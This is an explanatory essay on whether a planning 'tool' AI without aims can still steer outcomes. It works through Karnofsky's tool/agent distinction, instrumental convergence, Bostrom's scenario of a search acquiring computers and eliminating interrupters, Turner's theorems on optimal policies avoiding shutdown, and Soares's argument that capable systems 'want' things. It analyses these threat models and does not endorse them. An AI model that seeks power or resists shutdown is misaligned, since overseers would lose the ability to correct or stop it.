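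Asking the model to review its own statements isn't enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of using AI to formalize part of statistics, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to the surrounding work, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. Reviewing a statement is much easier than reviewing its proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long, but the reviewer has to understand the mathematics.

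Sometimes the reviewer also has to improve the question. Erdős problem 728 involves three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *n*, and asks how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*! exactly. (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.) If *b* equals *n*, then *k* equals *a*, the two products are identical, and *k* has no upper limit. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which describes a proof by Aristotle, explains that requiring *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by some fixed proportion can exclude such answers.

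## Can a search tool without aims still steer the outcome?

A proof of an Erdős problem changes little outside mathematics, whichever proof the search returns. Other search tools return plans, such as ways to cut a hospital's costs, and a plan has wider effects once somebody carries it out. Defenders of the neutrality claim can reply that the tool only found the plan and a person chose to follow it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a proposal for safe AI on this division of labour between tool and person.

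### A tool that only reports

Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the criticism. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no aim that would be served by tricking anyone into taking it.

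In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most existing software. Karnofsky expected that they could do the same with a far more capable system, and that the resulting tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

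Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action and keeps the best. A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Some fast methods guarantee only that the route they find is within a known factor of the shortest. If the shortest route is 10 kilometres and the factor is 1.2, any route of up to 12 kilometres meets the guarantee, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the driver gets. On harder problems, Yudkowsky argued, the best one can hope for is a good answer that depends partly on the user's goal and partly on which answers the algorithm can easily reach. A tool that only reports can therefore favour some answers for reasons other than the user's goal, just as a chess engine's evaluation function can favour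 early queen moves.

Yudkowsky also thought reporting was harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. Designers might respond by rewarding the system for reports that people understand or act on, but that creates new problems. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

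This example depends on the system scoring its reports by what people do after reading them. When a system instead scores each plan by what would happen if it were carried out, making the plan attractive doesn't raise its score, and the top plan may be one that nobody would accept. So Karnofsky's separation can remove an incentive for deception, if designers keep the reader's reaction out of the score. Yudkowsky complained that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify any of this and called it "just more English".

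### Steps that serve many goals

Even an honest report can contain a plan that takes its user somewhere unexpected. Suppose the ward manager asks a planning tool how to keep her shifts filled for a whole year, and it finds four plans:

| Plan | Shifts filled | Extra control the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Offer Ana and Ben overtime | 93% | None |
| Keep a list of agency nurses | 97% | None |
| Get authority to move nurses from other wards | 99% | Other wards' nurses |
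| Get that authority and take over the hospital's hiring budget | 99.9% | Other wards' nurses and the budget |

If she asks for the plan that fills the most shifts, the tool returns the last one. She never asked for control over other wards, and the tool has no use for it. The general argument has five steps:

1. A hard goal can fail in many ways, so a plan that reaches it has to cope with many obstacles.
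2. Money, staff, information and authority help with many kinds of obstacle, so they help with many different goals.
3. Plans that begin by acquiring such things therefore tend to succeed more often than plans that don't.
4. A search that ranks plans by success will tend to put them first.
5. Whoever carries out the top plan acquires the money, staff or authority, even if the search tool wanted nothing.

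AI researchers call the idea behind the second step *instrumental convergence*, because the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. On this argument, plans that work tend to involve acquiring resources, whatever finds them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful search for solutions can return ones that nobody intended. He also noted that a sophisticated program may first plan its search, deciding which areas to explore and how to use its computing power. Bostrom suggested that this planning could produce "an unorthodox idea", such as starting by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Both steps would help with almost any difficult search, much as extra authority would help the ward manager with almost any staffing problem.

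The argument's weak point is its claim that the best plans "tend" to involve gaining control. Four invented plans can't show how often that happens, and in many everyday tasks, such as finding the best route to the airport, it doesn't.

### Three times in four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the claim precise enough to prove. It studies *optimal policies*, where a policy specifies an action for every possible situation and an optimal one collects as much reward as possible. A policy is therefore a kind of complete plan, and the mathematics is the same whether a system carries out the plan or only reports it.

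Suppose one first move leads to a single final state and another leads to a choice of three. If the values of the four states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have no chance of occurring and each state is equally likely to be the most valuable. The best plan takes the second move whenever the most valuable state is one of the three it leads to, which happens three times in four.

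Turner and colleagues don't need random draws. They take any set of values and count the ways of rearranging them. For example, the values 9, 5, 3 and 1 can go on the four final states in 24 ways. The 9 lands on the single state in 6 of them and among the other three in 18, so the second move is best in 18 cases out of 24. The theorem extends this to larger worlds, including ones where chance affects what happens. Roughly, it runs:

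If one group of possible long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make it best to end up in the larger group as in the smaller one.

The theorem covers policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and it has some technical conditions about how the groups overlap.

One consequence is that the best policies tend to avoid being switched off, which is usually a single final state with no way out. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, moving left gets the player eaten, while other moves keep thousands of final states within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy avoids moving left, although most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score. The tendency can also be benign. A related result suggests that a robot crossing a room will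 tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it is irreversible and leaves fewer options.

Keeping options open isn't the best policy by definition, either. Turner and colleagues define a position's *power* as, roughly, the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. Their counterexample, which also appears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has the same figures as the following choice between two roads. One road takes a traveller to an inn, where she can settle or continue to a junction. The other goes straight to the junction, which leads to two towns. She wants to settle in whichever of the three places she likes best, and her liking for each is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of three such numbers averages 0.75 and the best of two averages 0.67, so the inn road offers more power.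 But two times in three her favourite place is a town, which she reaches sooner by the direct road, so the inn road is the better choice only one time in three.

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The results apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can observe everything. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can't observe everything.

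The count of rearrangements also gives every goal equal weight, but people choose goals for reasons. If the ward manager's objective gives the highest value to an outcome where the other wards keep their nurses, the best plan leaves those nurses alone, however many rearrangements favour taking them. So "three times in four" is not the probability that a plan for her ward will involve seizing control. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good objectives, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The manager's difficulty was simpler, because it hadn't occurred to her that a plan might suggest taking over other wards. If it had, she would have ruled that out.

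### Solving a problem and steering the world

Other critics accept that good plans may involve gaining control, but deny that this makes a search program dangerous. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, argues that people use the word for two kinds of system. The first solves a computational problem, such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a list of requirements. The second acts to push its surroundings towards a particular state, as people do.

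A system can have just one of these two abilities, searching or steering. A program that solves problems about choosing ingredients runs a search, but its answers don't steer the world unless someone connects them to something in a particularly creative way. A simple learning agent can reliably steer its environment without running a search, by looking up a learned action for each situation.

Skalse criticises Bostrom for moving from the first sense to the second without explanation. Bostrom starts with software that manages its own calculations well and ends with software that eliminates people who might interrupt it. Greater problem-solving power doesn't explain the change, because a program that does nothing but solve enormous problems may solve them better than one that also resists being switched off.

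Some readers objected that every program runs on a physical computer, so it always affects its surroundings a little. Others answered that a computer can warm the room without pushing the world towards any chosen state. A stronger objection was that training can alter a system from outside, so one that starts as a problem-solver may later come to steer its environment.

In one more reply, which is closer to the case of the ward, a reader imagines someone encoding the workings of the world in a logical formula, then using a powerful solver to find actions that achieve a goal. The solver only solves the formula, but its solution is a plan for steering the world. When another reader asked how to classify a solver that finds such plans without carrying them out, the first reader leaned towards calling it a mere problem-solver.

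I think that answer is right about the solver, and Skalse's objection to Bostrom's scenario is a good one. But it doesn't refute the argument from plans. Even if the ward manager's tool is only a problem-solver, she will still end up in charge of other wards' nurses if she follows its top plan.

### Bounded services and short-term goals

If the plan itself is the problem, designers can limit the kinds of plans a tool may produce. Drexler (2019) objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of advanced AI usually imagine a single mind pursuing its preferences, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes thinking of general intelligence as a collection of services, each with a bounded job.

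A rota service, for example, might only be able to assign listed nurses to listed shifts. It couldn't propose taking over the hiring budget, just as a chess engine can't propose bribing the arbiter. This protection comes from limiting the options the service can consider, so the hospital also loses any good ideas outside those limits. The hospital could also lose the protection by combining services. If one service drafts strategies and others arrange budgets and transfers, the manager's fourth plan becomes possible again, even though each service does only its own job.

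In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals, because people can judge each result on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal. Their category of short-term AI is wider than Karnofsky's category of tools, since it includes systems that drive cars or trade shares.

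A short-term goal leaves less room for acquiring power. Authority over other wards would help the manager fill a year of shifts, but it may be no use for next week's rota if the hospital takes a month to grant it. Barak and Edelman also expect most of AI's advantage to lie in short-term work. They think company strategy is similar to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models predict the next few days better than simple averages do but lose that edge as the forecast gets longer.

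Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. The heads of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They infer that extra skill at processing information matters less in long-term jobs. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies choose their leaders for other qualities too, and we can infer little from differences among people about systems with very different abilities.

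They wrote when GPT-3 was current, and models have since taken on much longer tasks. But the engineering tasks in OWE-Bench, which take up to 18 hours, would still count as short-term by their definition because a test can grade the finished work. It is harder to say whether people will be content to use AI only for work of that kind.

### Refusing a plan

Karnofsky's main safeguard is that the user can refuse. The ward manager can see that the fourth plan would take over the hiring budget and reject it. The tool then offers the plan with the next-highest score, which still gives her control over other wards' nurses. She has to reject that one too before she reaches the agency list, and by then she has given up nearly three percentage points of filled shifts. Refusal works only if she recognises what the plans have in common and accepts a worse score.

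She can do this because her plans are short and she knows the hospital. Yudkowsky's example of a plan that people can't judge is a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cure for cancer. If people can't work out how the resulting protein will fold, they have to trust the recommendation without checking it or give up the possible cure.

Barak and Edelman are more hopeful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took people thousands of years to discover. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI adviser that explains each recommendation in measurable terms. It might, for example, suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. They contrast this adviser with an AI chief executive whose strategy, like a deep queen sacrifice in chess, has no short explanation and pays off only if people follow it to the end. They doubt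 that sensible company boards would trust such a system blindly.

Users may also stop wanting to approve each action. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking permission. A car applies stability control in a skid without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy and sell far faster than anyone could approve the orders. Where a human decision is slow or adds little, users have a reason to let the tool act on its own recommendations. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents then disappears, although the tool's calculation hasn't changed.

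### Does a chess engine want to win?

People who call AI a mere tool cite chess engines as powerful programs that want nothing, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses them to argue almost the opposite. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he proposes that an AI "wants" an outcome in a behavioural sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

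He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would ordinarily call a blender eager to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably say it had a goal. A strong chess engine meets the behavioural test on the board, because it adjusts to its opponent's moves and steers the game towards checkmate.

In this sense, a chess engine's "wanting" to win is the same thing as its ability to win. Soares argues that for long tasks in a world full of surprises, capability largely consists of returning to a target after each setback, so people can't have the capability without the direction. This contradicts the claim that a neutral tool adds capability but no direction. He adds that the target may differ from the one the designers trained for or the user requested. He also warns that a system that tries to get around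 every obstacle may try to get around an attempt to switch it off.

Soares calls his own argument vague and close to a tautology. If "wanting" just means reliably reaching a target, then capable systems want things by definition, but that doesn't show they will resist being switched off. A chess engine overcomes its opponent's moves but does nothing to stop someone closing the program, because closing the program isn't a move in the game. A critical review posted below the essay gives other reasons the conclusion might not hold. A system might also want to behave with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims, or people might keep themselves in the loop.

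That last suggestion returns to Karnofsky's tool. Chess shows that a person in the loop changes the outcome only by sometimes rejecting the tool's recommendations. An engine that only recommends moves doesn't steer the game, since a player can ignore it. But if the player makes every move it recommends, the game heads for checkmate as reliably as if the engine had moved the pieces itself. The player and the engine together then want to win in Soares's sense, even if the player isn't thinking about winning.

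The chess engine is a poor example of a tool without direction because it steers strongly towards one result. People find this harmless because they chose the result and the engine can affect only the game.

### Whose direction is it?

How the ward manager words her request determines how much of the steering comes from the task and how much from the tool. If she requires at least 99% of shifts to be filled, two plans qualify, and both give her control over other wards' nurses. Any tool that meets her objective has to return one of them, so the swap test shows no difference on this point. The control comes from the task, given the hospital she works in, rather than from the tool.

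If she requires only 95%, the agency list also qualifies. One tool might return the plan with the highest score, as Karnofsky's would, while another returns the plan that changes least. Both plans meet her objective, but only one gives her authority over other wards. If that difference persists across many requests, at least one of the tools is steering outcomes in a direction she didn't specify. Returning the highest-scoring plan is also a designer's choice, even if it seems the natural default.

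The manager is responsible for the goal and for how strict it is. She can lower the target, rule out changes to other wards, or reject the tool's plan. To do any of these, she has to notice that the plan involves control over other people. The nurses on the other wards also have an interest in the plan, but they don't set the objective.

Even when the pressure to take nurses from other wards comes entirely from the task, a tool's capability can affect whether it happens. A weaker tool might have found only two options, overtime and the agency list. Asked for the plan that fills the most shifts, it would have returned the agency list, and the other wards would have kept their nurses. The stronger tool has the same task and no aims of its own either, but it finds the plan that takes nurses from those wards.
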